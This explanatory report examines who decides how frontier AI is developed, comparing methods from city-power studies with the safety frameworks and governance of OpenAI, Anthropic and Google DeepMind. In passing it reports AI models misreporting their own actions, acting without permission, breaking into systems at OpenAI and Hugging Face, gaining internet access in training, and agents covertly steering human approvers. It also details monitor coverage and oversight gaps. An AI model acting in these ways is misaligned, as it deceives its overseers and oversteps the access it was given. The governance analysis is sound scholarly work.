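# Who decides how AI is developed: whether there is a single decision point, and how to find who has influence

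## The question, and three ways to look for the people who decide

People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that a single small group decides how it is developed. The decisions are about which systems to train, how much to spend on them, which tests they must pass, and when and to whom to release them. A few companies make most of these decisions, but people who know the industry disagree about whether a few people inside those companies make them.

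Critics of the industry mostly think that a few people decide how AI is developed. Dans (2025), in *AI is already shaping the future*, writes of a small group of executives in Silicon Valley boardrooms whose decisions will affect billions of people, most of whom will learn of them too late. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of releasing their systems without asking for anybody's consent. At a summit in Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a few countries or a few billionaires must not decide the future of AI. The columnist who reported the remark in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* answered that they already do. On 17 June 2026, AI chief executives joined the leaders of the G7 countries for a working lunch. The Fulcrum, quoting Axios, describes the executives as "seated and treated like heads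 of nation-states themselves", though their attendance does not show that anyone there decided anything.

People who work at AI companies, or are thinking of joining one, defend the choice by arguing that somebody will build the technology, so careful people had better have a seat at the table. This defence holds only if those people change what happens. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, mentions staff who resigned because they found they had too little effect on their company's direction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Afterwards, the researchers Sharma and Monalisa asked in the Indian Express why companies that compete for capital still largely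 decide how fast AI is developed.

The companies that matter most here are the few that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI companies. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff and run by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, co-founded by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Mistral in France and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies differ a good deal in their ownership and charters.

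### Three rival answers

One view is that a few leaders decide how AI is developed: the chief executive, some close colleagues, and perhaps the largest investors. Everyone else carries out what they want. The best argument for this view is that leaders control the money needed to train a single model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. The Brookings commentary concedes this, even though it argues that staff hold the power.

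A rival answer is that many people each make a small part of the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The people who make such choices are also hard to replace. An AI technologist told the Brookings author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Although the number has since grown, standout researchers receive $5 million a year or more. When one company's board dismissed its chief executive, the staff got the chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave together. Scarcity gives people bargaining power, but they may not use it. The Brookings author admits that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, and that those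 who resign are replaced, often by people with similar ideas.

The remaining answer is that competition leaves nobody free to decide. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had spoken of the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" on Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its best models more slowly. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis approved of the direction but left the details open. Yet the leaders of the largest laboratories also said that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, arguing that a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

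A cautious reader might not take that testimony quite at face value, since an executive who points to rivals is also offering an excuse. The same paper states that each company can slow its own pace, though none can slow the others. So each company does have a choice, though slowing down has drawbacks. To show that competition determines what companies do, one would need to find leaders with different temperaments, in companies with different owners, who all end up doing the same thing.

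| Answer | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A few leaders decide | The same names recur across unrelated decisions; leaders prevail when staff object; a new leader brings a different choice | Leaders approve nearly everything that reaches them and seldom alter it |
| Many people decide in small pieces | Staff have closed off most options before a proposal reaches the top; different people matter in different decisions | A leader overturns months of staff work, and the reversal holds |
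| Competition leaves nobody free | Companies with different leaders make the same choice at about the same time; leaders who want to slow down do not | One company holds back while its rivals go on, and keeps its position |

All three could be right about different decisions in the same company. For example, pressure from rivals might determine the month of a release, while the chief executive sets the budget and a team of eight chooses the tests.

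### What it means to decide

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "decide" for several things. Suppose a primary school is choosing where to take its ten-year-olds on a trip. Under the school's rules, only the head teacher may sign the approval form. The head has formal authority, meaning the right to decide, which can come from a law, a company charter, a contract or a written policy.

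But the deputy head has already cut twenty possible destinations down to a castle and a farm, and written a page of notes on each. This is agenda-setting, which means influencing which options and evidence reach the person who decides. The school's insurer has a veto, the power to stop a decision but not to make a different one, because it can refuse to cover any trip it thinks dangerous. Then a class teacher mentions over coffee that last year's farm was muddy and dull, and the head picks the castle.

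The teacher has no authority over the trip but does have influence, which is the difference a party makes to what is decided. One test is to ask where the children would have gone if the teacher had kept quiet. If the head already preferred the castle, the teacher's remark made no difference. The deputy and the insurer can also have influence, through the shortlist and the veto.

Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. If a child goes missing at the castle, the head must explain the choice to parents and governors and could lose the job over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call having to explain a decision answerability, and they reserve accountability for cases where the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction, a remedy or a sanction. The teacher who talked the head out of the farm probably won't have to explain anything or face any consequence.

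A decision point is the person, meeting or body whose choice settles an open matter. In the school, it seems to be the head, who signs. But if the head had no preference between the castle and the farm, the deputy settled more by working on the list that evening than the head did by signing. The claim about one room means that AI has a single decision point, or that the same group of people decides at all of them.

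### Hunter in Atlanta

American social scientists argued over the same claim about cities for much of the 1950s and 1960s, and developed three research methods in the process. The sociologist G. William Domhoff summarizes the methods in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* as three questions: who sits, who stands out and who wins.

A researcher using the positional method lists the people who hold posts of authority and maps the ties between them. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff did this for New Haven, Connecticut, as it stood in 1959. He reports that shared directors linked 54 of the 60 local firms with assets of $1 million or more. The largest bank had 52 connections to 28 organisations through its board of 25, and 24 of the 25 directors belonged to at least one of three exclusive clubs. The map shows who could easily have acted together, but not whether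 they did.

Floyd Hunter, a social worker turned sociologist, devised the reputational method, which asks informed people who stands out. Hunter used it to study Atlanta in *Community Power Structure* (1953), which gave the city a false name. According to Domhoff's *Atlanta*, Hunter began with lists of 175 leaders in business, government, civic life and society. A panel of 14 well-informed professionals picked out the most important. Hunter took the 40 people with the most votes, managed to interview 27 of them, and asked each who the top leaders were, how well they knew one another and what the city's two main issues were. Only five people outside the list of 40 received four or more nominations. Hunter also put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the black community and 14 planners and welfare workers.

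The interviewees described a small group, mainly owners, top executives and corporate lawyers, who lived in the same neighbourhood and sat on each other's boards. Most interviewees named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the city's most important leader. But when asked who should head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of Georgia Power & Light, because the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs. Even in this small group, the most powerful person was not the one who would run a given project.

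Hunter's account of how a policy began comes closest in this literature to describing "the room". Friends tried out an idea at lunch or at a club. If it seemed sound, they checked it informally with other business circles, changed it where necessary, and took it to one of two private discussion groups, the "49 club" or the "101 club". A committee might follow, and perhaps a private talk with the newspaper. The group could still drop the idea, and often did if it expected public resistance. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic body proposed the policy in public only after these steps, when little remained except to carry it out.

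But Hunter doubted that Atlanta had a single pyramid of power. He saw several overlapping crowds, and bankers might lead on one issue and utility companies on another. People who cite Atlanta as proof that a single group runs a city claim more than Hunter did.

### Dahl in New Haven

Political scientists objected that Hunter had collected opinions about power without examining what anyone did with it. Robert Dahl of Yale University responded with *Who Governs?* (Dahl, 1961), a study of New Haven. He used the decisional method, which means reconstructing particular decisions to see who won.

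Dahl first tested whether the city's social and economic elites were the same people. He counted 231 "social notables", from families who attended the city's debutante balls, and 238 "economic notables", mostly company heads, bank directors and large property owners. Only 24 people were on both lists. Domhoff has since argued that a debutante ball is a poor measure of an upper class, and found far more overlap using club membership. Dahl then chose three areas of public life: party nominations for office, public education and urban renewal, which meant clearing and rebuilding large parts of the city with federal money. In education he picked eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, on matters from eye tests to teacher promotions. In each area, he used interviews and records to find the people who had successfully initiated or vetoed a proposal.

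Few people had, but they were mostly different people in each area and seldom the notables. In urban renewal, the notables turned up 27 times more often than chance would predict but still made up only a tenth of the participants. Many of them sat on an advisory committee that, in Dahl's judgement, did what the mayor wanted. That mayor, Richard Lee, was the person who appeared across the areas. In *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, the sociologist Dennis Wrong remarked that if one man governed New Haven it was Lee, though Lee led a coalition whose terms limited what a mayor could do.

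Dahl considered five possible patterns: secret agreement among the wealthy, a coalition around a strong elected executive, a coalition of chieftains who bargain as near-equals, separate domains whose leaders leave one another alone, and open conflict between rivals. He rejected only the first. None of the fifty prominent citizens whom the researchers interviewed had even hinted at it. The other four had each existed in New Haven at some time or in some area, so a choice between a single decision point and none leaves out other possibilities.

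### Why the two studies disagreed

Both men found that few people shape policy directly. They disagreed about whether business leaders were behind most important policies and whether elected officials led or followed.

Hunter and Dahl disagreed partly because they started looking in different places. Hunter asked where policies come from and heard about businessmen's lunches, while Dahl started with proposals that had reached public institutions and found officials. An idea that Atlanta's businessmen dropped over coffee could appear in Hunter's interviews, but not in a count of public victories and defeats. A mayor who spends a year bargaining for votes and federal grants will dominate such a count. *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics* (Anton, 1963) makes the general point that the two schools got different results partly because they made different assumptions about what they were studying.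 Critics, including Petras (1970) in *Aseptic Neutrality*, also complained that Dahl's method left out decisions by private corporations.

The cities may also have differed. When the political scientist M. Kent Jennings asked about reputations in Atlanta again, his list included 23 of Hunter's top 27 names. He also examined particular issues and found that most of the people with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one of them. Carol Thometz's study of Dallas, which Domhoff cites, reached the same conclusion by all three methods. So the reputational method's harshest critics were wrong to suppose that the ruling groups it identifies are based only on gossip.

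The New Haven case is less settled. Domhoff, who openly sides with Hunter, went back to the archives and Dahl's interview transcripts and concluded that business leaders and Yale had backed urban renewal earlier and more strongly than anyone else. One official had told Dahl's team that nothing happened in the city without the largest bank's support. Domhoff grants that Mayor Lee and his aides did much of the work of carrying out the programme. He and Dahl can therefore agree about who ran it while disagreeing about who started it, and that disagreement matters a great deal in judging Dahl's conclusions.

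### The same methods in an AI company

Someone who applied the positional method to a frontier AI company would list its directors, senior executives, large investors and the members of any safety committee, and note who holds more than one position. Much of this information is public, and the work takes days. The list would miss a researcher who has no title but whose choice of training data determines what a model can do, and it would include directors who approve whatever is put before them. Wrong thinks that confusing the means of power with its use is perhaps the most common basic error in the field.

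With the reputational method, one would ask engineers, former employees, outside testers and journalists whom a person has to convince to get something done. This would reveal the untitled researcher, but fame can distort the answers. Chief executives of AI companies appear on magazine covers and testify before Congress, so people who have never been inside the companies' offices will name them for every decision, including ones the executives never heard about. A high reputation also doesn't guarantee success. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, recalls a reputational study of Seattle that identified big businessmen as the city's power structure. The main issue of the period was a proposed "right-to-work" law, which would have restricted compulsory union membership. Most of the top names favoured it but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed.

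The decisional method requires records and frank witnesses. Dahl was unusually lucky to have both, as a Yale professor studying a mayor who had previously worked for Yale. Outsiders have much less access to an AI company, and the decisions they can reconstruct are mostly those that ended in a lawsuit, a resignation or a leak. A researcher who studies only these contested decisions will learn who wins disputes, but may learn little about a budget that everyone accepted without discussion.

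Even so, the particular decision is the best place to begin. Dahl gave the main reason in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), three years before he published the New Haven study. He argued that the belief that "they" run things can take a form nobody could disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, there must be hidden leaders behind them, and if the hidden leaders do not rule either, others must stand behind those. The claim that a handful of people control AI has the same weakness. A claim about a particular decision can be shown to be false, such as the claim that the chief executive moved a certain model's release from autumn to spring over the testing team's objections. One can find out who proposed the date, who objected, which alternatives somebody had already dropped and whether the objections changed anything.

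The other two methods can then catch what the reconstruction missed. If the company's rules required a safety committee to approve the release, but the committee doesn't appear in the reconstruction, then either it approved the release routinely, it acted earlier, or somebody went around it. Each possibility calls for a different follow-up question. If five people from different departments all name the same research director, who attended none of the recorded meetings, it makes sense to look at the earlier point where someone chose the options. Jennings combined reputations and issues in much this way in Atlanta.

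Studying one decision is not enough, because Dahl's results differed from one area to the next. Schumaker's *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power* examined 29 issues in Lawrence, Kansas, between 1977 and 1987. Someone outside an AI company is unlikely to manage that many. Four or five are enough to start with, if they include some dull ones, such as how to divide computing power between teams or how many people to assign to testing. When the methods conflict, it is usually better to rely on the reconstruction for who changed the outcome and on the interviews for which ideas never became proposals.

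## Following a decision through the company, from research idea to release

The release is the easiest decision about an AI model to put a date on, because the company announces it. By then, staff have worked on the model for months and settled most of what it can do. To reconstruct the decision, it helps to work backwards from the release, asking at each stage which options were still open and who ruled them out.

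In rough order, researchers pick a direction, somebody gives them computing power to pursue it, and the company pretrains a large model on a vast quantity of text. In post-training, staff shape the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and actions. A document sets out how the model should behave. Other staff test whether it can do dangerous things. Employees then start using the model for their own work, which is called internal deployment. After that, the company releases the model to the public and sometimes later decides to restrict or withdraw it.

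### From a research idea to a trained model

AI companies guard how they organise training. One of the few public accounts is *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in Interconnects, a newsletter about building models. Its writer spoke off the record with leaders at frontier laboratories. The article advises managers, so it probably describes well-run teams better than typical ones.

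Leaders can move resources towards a research area, but only the people training models can tell whether the work is succeeding. A leader can also order a team to follow a technical plan that its experiments do not support. Such orders sometimes succeed because many techniques work, but Interconnects warns against making a habit of them. A leader who always follows the experiments has little influence over which technique a team uses, but may have a great deal over which area it works on.

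Most ideas are dropped long before a leader hears of them. Researchers can test an idea on a small model and drop it without a meeting if it fails. Between July and November 2024, the research institute Ai2 built Tülu 3 by further training models that Meta had pretrained. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions. It ran 80% or more of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), about 19% on a model with 70 billion, and only a handful on the full-sized model with 405 billion. Interconnects describes testing on the smallest useful model as a core principle of the field.

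Computing power was the main limit on Tülu 3, so whoever allocates it has a large say in which ideas get tested. The allocation can change quickly. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. An increase like that could come from one executive's order, or from hundreds of researchers each starting more AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Following safety rules also takes computing power. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated that new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needs of the work being monitored.

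Starting a main pretraining run is the hardest early choice to undo. Companies do only a few such runs a year, so an improvement that misses one has to wait for the next. Interconnects finds that a company can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but not to the group that makes the final choices about data and architecture (the model's basic design). Senior people normally make the go/no-go decision on the run, but by then that small group has settled the design, and few executives could propose another.

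Choices about data and rewards are far more common and leave fewer records. Suppose an engineer rewards a model for finishing tasks but forgets to penalise it for exaggerating what it did. The model may learn to exaggerate, even though nobody decided that it should.

### The document on how the model should behave

Several companies publish their rules for model behaviour, including Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026 and opened it to public comment for six weeks. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, widen their task without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Outsiders could influence that wording, but Microsoft decides what to do with their comments.

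The wording matters only if training follows it, and the people who write about a model's character may work separately from those who design its training. Interconnects recommends that separation for larger teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans to log all critical development work and to use AI to look for training data or processes that conflict with the constitution. Anthropic presumably plans this search because it thinks practice can depart from the text. Finding out who settled a particular behaviour therefore requires asking both who wrote the sentence about it and who turned that sentence into a reward.

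The table below lists all nine stages. Companies publish little about who approves the first five, so those rows show a likely pattern rather than any specific company's rules.

| Stage | Who usually proposes | Who supplies evidence | Who approves | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Researchers and technical leads | The same people, from small experiments | Research leaders | Easy at first, harder once a team has formed around it |
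| Division of computing power | Heads of research and product teams | Teams, from results and forecasts | Senior executives | Leaders can change future shares, but not recover what teams have used |
| Start of the main training run | Pretraining leads | Researchers, from smaller models | Senior executives | Very hard, with only a few runs a year |
| Data and training rewards | Engineers and researchers | The same people, from scores of trial versions | Technical leads | Easy beforehand; afterwards it takes more training |
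| Behaviour document | A specialist team | Staff who study how models behave | Senior leaders | Easy to edit, slower to change in the model |
| Danger tests | Safety staff | Safety staff, sometimes outside testers | Safety leaders or an advisory group | Easy to repeat if time allows |
| Internal deployment | Teams that want to use the model | Safety and monitoring staff | Senior staff after a safety review | Easy to end, but the model's work remains |
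| Release | Research and product leaders | Safety staff, through written reports | The chief executive or other top leaders | The company can withdraw access, but not recall downloaded copies |
| Later restriction | Monitoring and safety staff | Staff who investigate incidents | Often nobody whom the company has named | Easy to lift |

### What remains for the release meeting

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it did so because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain's public explanation does not establish that Jain made the decision.

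The episode suggests that release meetings are more than a formality. But by then the company could only release the model, release it with restrictions, wait, or refuse. It could not quickly make the model honest, because the fault presumably lay in months of training. People at a release meeting mostly have a veto, and using it becomes more expensive with each stage the model has passed.

They also judge a model against a list of dangers that other people wrote. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it split up its older Model Autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement on the main list and moved a model's ability to copy itself and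 resist shutdown to a secondary list for further research. Whoever argued for that change influenced later release decisions without taking part in them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, provides another example. The company believes that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than testing before release. That may be sensible, but leaders approving a release will then have less test evidence about manipulation than about biological weapons.

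The evidence comes mostly from inside the companies. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still do much of their testing in-house. Google DeepMind, for example, combines automated tests with specialist teams who try to get round a model's safeguards.

Internal deployment has usually begun by this time too, and it can harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI reported two episodes of serious misbehaviour by models that the public had never used in that form. One involved a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the other, an unreleased model posted private test results online, and OpenAI pulled it back. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication Transformer that it was like an aeroplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Looking only at release decisions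 would miss the decision that exposed Hugging Face.

### How OpenAI decides

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main published safety framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Automated tests first indicate whether a model may have crossed a danger threshold. Experts may then examine the model more closely. Staff send one report on the results and another on the planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

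OpenAI's advisory group assesses the danger and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule that lets leaders decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the leadership and can reverse its decision. The group has more control over what is assessed than over the final decision, because it approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm.

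According to later documents, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. That record would be the first thing to ask for in an investigation, since it would show what the leaders assumed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so not every model necessarily reaches the group.

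OpenAI requires strong safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and even during development for a model with Critical capability. For a Critical cybersecurity capability, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, called the original framework out of date and, according to eWeek, began preparing a new version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time and described the stronger safeguards this required.

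The halt rule was therefore weaker than it first appears. A halt lasts only until OpenAI decides what would be safe enough, so the people who write that specification largely determine its length. Even so, the threshold seems to have changed what the company did. By 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI follows that rule, it will move part of the safety decision to a point where staff can still change the model.

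### How Anthropic decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which covers the company's models together and appears every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same.

The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create.

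The officer has an unusually broad job, which includes approving relevant development and deployment decisions, interpreting the policy and proposing changes to it with the chief executive. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. A senior scientist can spot a weak test that a lawyer would miss, but one who helps lead the research also has reasons to want it to continue. The procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

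Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If it deploys a model internally between reports and finds that the model raises significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. The next report must then discuss how the company made the deployment decision, which helps anyone investigating later but comes too late to change the decision.

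The rules themselves take competition into account. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to bringing risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. People who believe that competition leaves nobody free to decide can cite this change, while those who believe that leaders decide can reply that Anthropic's leaders chose to make it.

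### How Google DeepMind decides

Google DeepMind's framework is harder to follow from outside. It sets Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lists safeguards the company may apply when a model reaches them. Corporate governance bodies review the important steps. The February 2025 version named the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples.

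Stelling and colleagues complain that the framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether they advise or oversee. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identifies Tom Lue as both general counsel and head of governance. A reader can work out who recommends and who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic, but for Google DeepMind they would have to ask which council considered a particular model and whether it could have refused.

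### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On the governance criteria, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

Rules for go/no-go decisions were the strongest part of the frameworks' decision-making. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for them, and six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 75%. The companies did much worse at naming the people responsible for each risk. Microsoft scored 75% because it gives this responsibility to designated senior executives. Anthropic and Nvidia scored 50%, and the other nine, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive risk officer, and Stelling and colleagues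 could not tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

These scores measure what companies have written. A company could have someone clearly responsible for each risk without publishing their names, or it could publish excellent rules and ignore them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its scores describe an older version. Within those limits, the frameworks were clearer about when a company should stop than about who must stop it.

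The gap is widest for decisions to restrict a model later. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford University and SaferAI, the organisation behind the December scores. They studied a generic company based on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but no named role with the job of withdrawing it. The public documents also didn't identify who had the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside each company may well hold these jobs, but an outsider would not know whom to ask.

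### How staff shape outcomes without authority

Much of what leaders approve depends on people without the authority to approve it, such as the core training teams. Interconnects reports that the most effective of these teams stay small as the companies around them grow, so a few technical leads decide what goes into a model that thousands of colleagues will work on or sell. Their choices stand unless someone senior objects, and few senior people know enough to object in time.

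Defaults, meaning what happens if nobody acts, can have as much effect. The analysis that Help Net Security describes found that controls can weaken through decisions that each look sensible. Staff grant one more exception to an access rule, or delete a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. After a year the company has looser controls, though nobody decided to loosen them overall. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a default that favors stopping. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the company halts the process that triggered it. An employee who is unsure or busy therefore causes a stop, so whoever wrote the rule may affect more outcomes than anyone who later applies it.

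The wording of test results can matter just as much. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Suppose a tester has inconclusive results on biological weapons. The tester could truthfully write either "we found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold" or "we cannot rule out that it did", but the second wording favours stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes the final determination as a holistic judgement, which gives the person who writes the summary a good deal of influence. Anthropic's procedure limits this influence somewhat, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive colleagues' criticisms along with the draft.

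Hiring affects research more slowly. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could repeat methods like those of Tülu 3, whereas developing new techniques takes more researchers. If a manager fills every vacancy with engineers, the team is more likely to refine known methods, whatever the official research plan. Companies may also prefer applicants who already agree with their direction, which would reduce later objections, but there is little public evidence about how much such views count in hiring.

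### The delay between May and July 2026

If information stays in one team, the company may never face the decision it should prompt. In May 2026 OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in the company's internal training and tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

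For about two months, the company had a warning and apparently did not treat it as a reason to reconsider the tests. The engineers who saw the traffic did not recognise what it meant, and the leaders, who had the authority to stop the tests, apparently did not know there was anything to decide. If this account is right, the tests continued by default.

A better-informed leadership might have stopped in May. A later incident, in which information reached people with authority and they acted on it, gives some support to that view. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

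The comparison is imperfect because everyone at OpenAI was on guard by September. In May, the same leaders might have accepted a reassuring explanation for odd traffic and carried on. Still, the engineers who first interpret a signal can greatly affect what happens, even when they don't intend to decide anything. OpenAI has since built a system that cuts off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to understand an alert and give the order.

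### How much has passed to AI agents

Some of the people in this account now delegate a large part of their work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Delegation has gone furthest in carrying out research. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's systems.

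Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Anthropic did not find Claude operating fully autonomously in any part of the work it measured. The 26% is the company's own figure, and because it is an average, agents could be leading every task in one line of research and very few in another.

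Review is also largely automated. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see at most about 0.0001% of agent activity on the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, staff escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for human review. Reviewing so little is not necessarily careless, since most sessions are probably routine. But the few employees who set the monitors' rules have a good deal of influence, because those rules determine what people see.

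People still make go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list the decision-makers as Responsible Scaling Officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety and security committees. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. People also still set the general direction of research, though in one Anthropic project that was their only meaningful contribution, because agents designed every experiment.

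Someone who keeps final approval may still not control the decision. Pistillo and colleagues, citing a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, argue that people who approve options prepared by others tend to ratify what they receive. They also cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly instructed AI agents to favour a particular option, and the people using the agents chose that option 86% of the time. How much influence this shows depends on how often people would have chosen the same option unaided. Even if no one has bad intentions, an executive with full formal authority can add almost nothing to a decision if agents run the tests, summarise the results and draft the recommendation.

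Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because those systems might manipulate the results. The company has also told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not yet said which ones.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a direct test modelled on airport security, where officials add images of fictitious weapons to X-ray displays to see whether screeners notice them. A company could mix deliberately flawed proposals with those that agents send for approval and count how many the responsible people reject. The count would show whether an executive is making decisions or only signing them. Companies have begun testing their automated monitors in a similar way, but none has published such a test of the people responsible for approvals.

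## Reading who has authority on paper

Company documents usually show who appointed the executives who approve training runs and releases, and who could replace them. Outsiders can get these documents far more easily than the minutes of a release meeting, especially once a company sells shares to the public, because American securities law then requires it to tell investors who controls it. Anthropic did this in October 2026 in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders.

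### What to look up, and in what order

The first thing to check is who elects the directors. In most American companies, shareholders elect them, with one vote per share, and can also remove them. But a company may issue several classes of share with different voting rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. A list of the largest owners can therefore mislead, so it is better to find out how many votes each class carries and whether any class fills certain board seats by itself.

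The next thing to check is who appoints and removes the chief executive. Normally the board does, as Anthropic explained in a 2023 post about its own governance, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders who want a new chief executive usually have to replace directors first. That can take years if directors serve staggered terms, because only some seats come up for election each year.

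The power to amend the rules matters as much, since whoever has it may be able to change both of those arrangements. A company's charter outranks its bylaws, and both outrank policies such as a safety framework. Under the usual rule in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, the directors propose a change to the charter and the shareholders vote on it. A charter can also require a larger majority or the consent of the holders of one class of shares.

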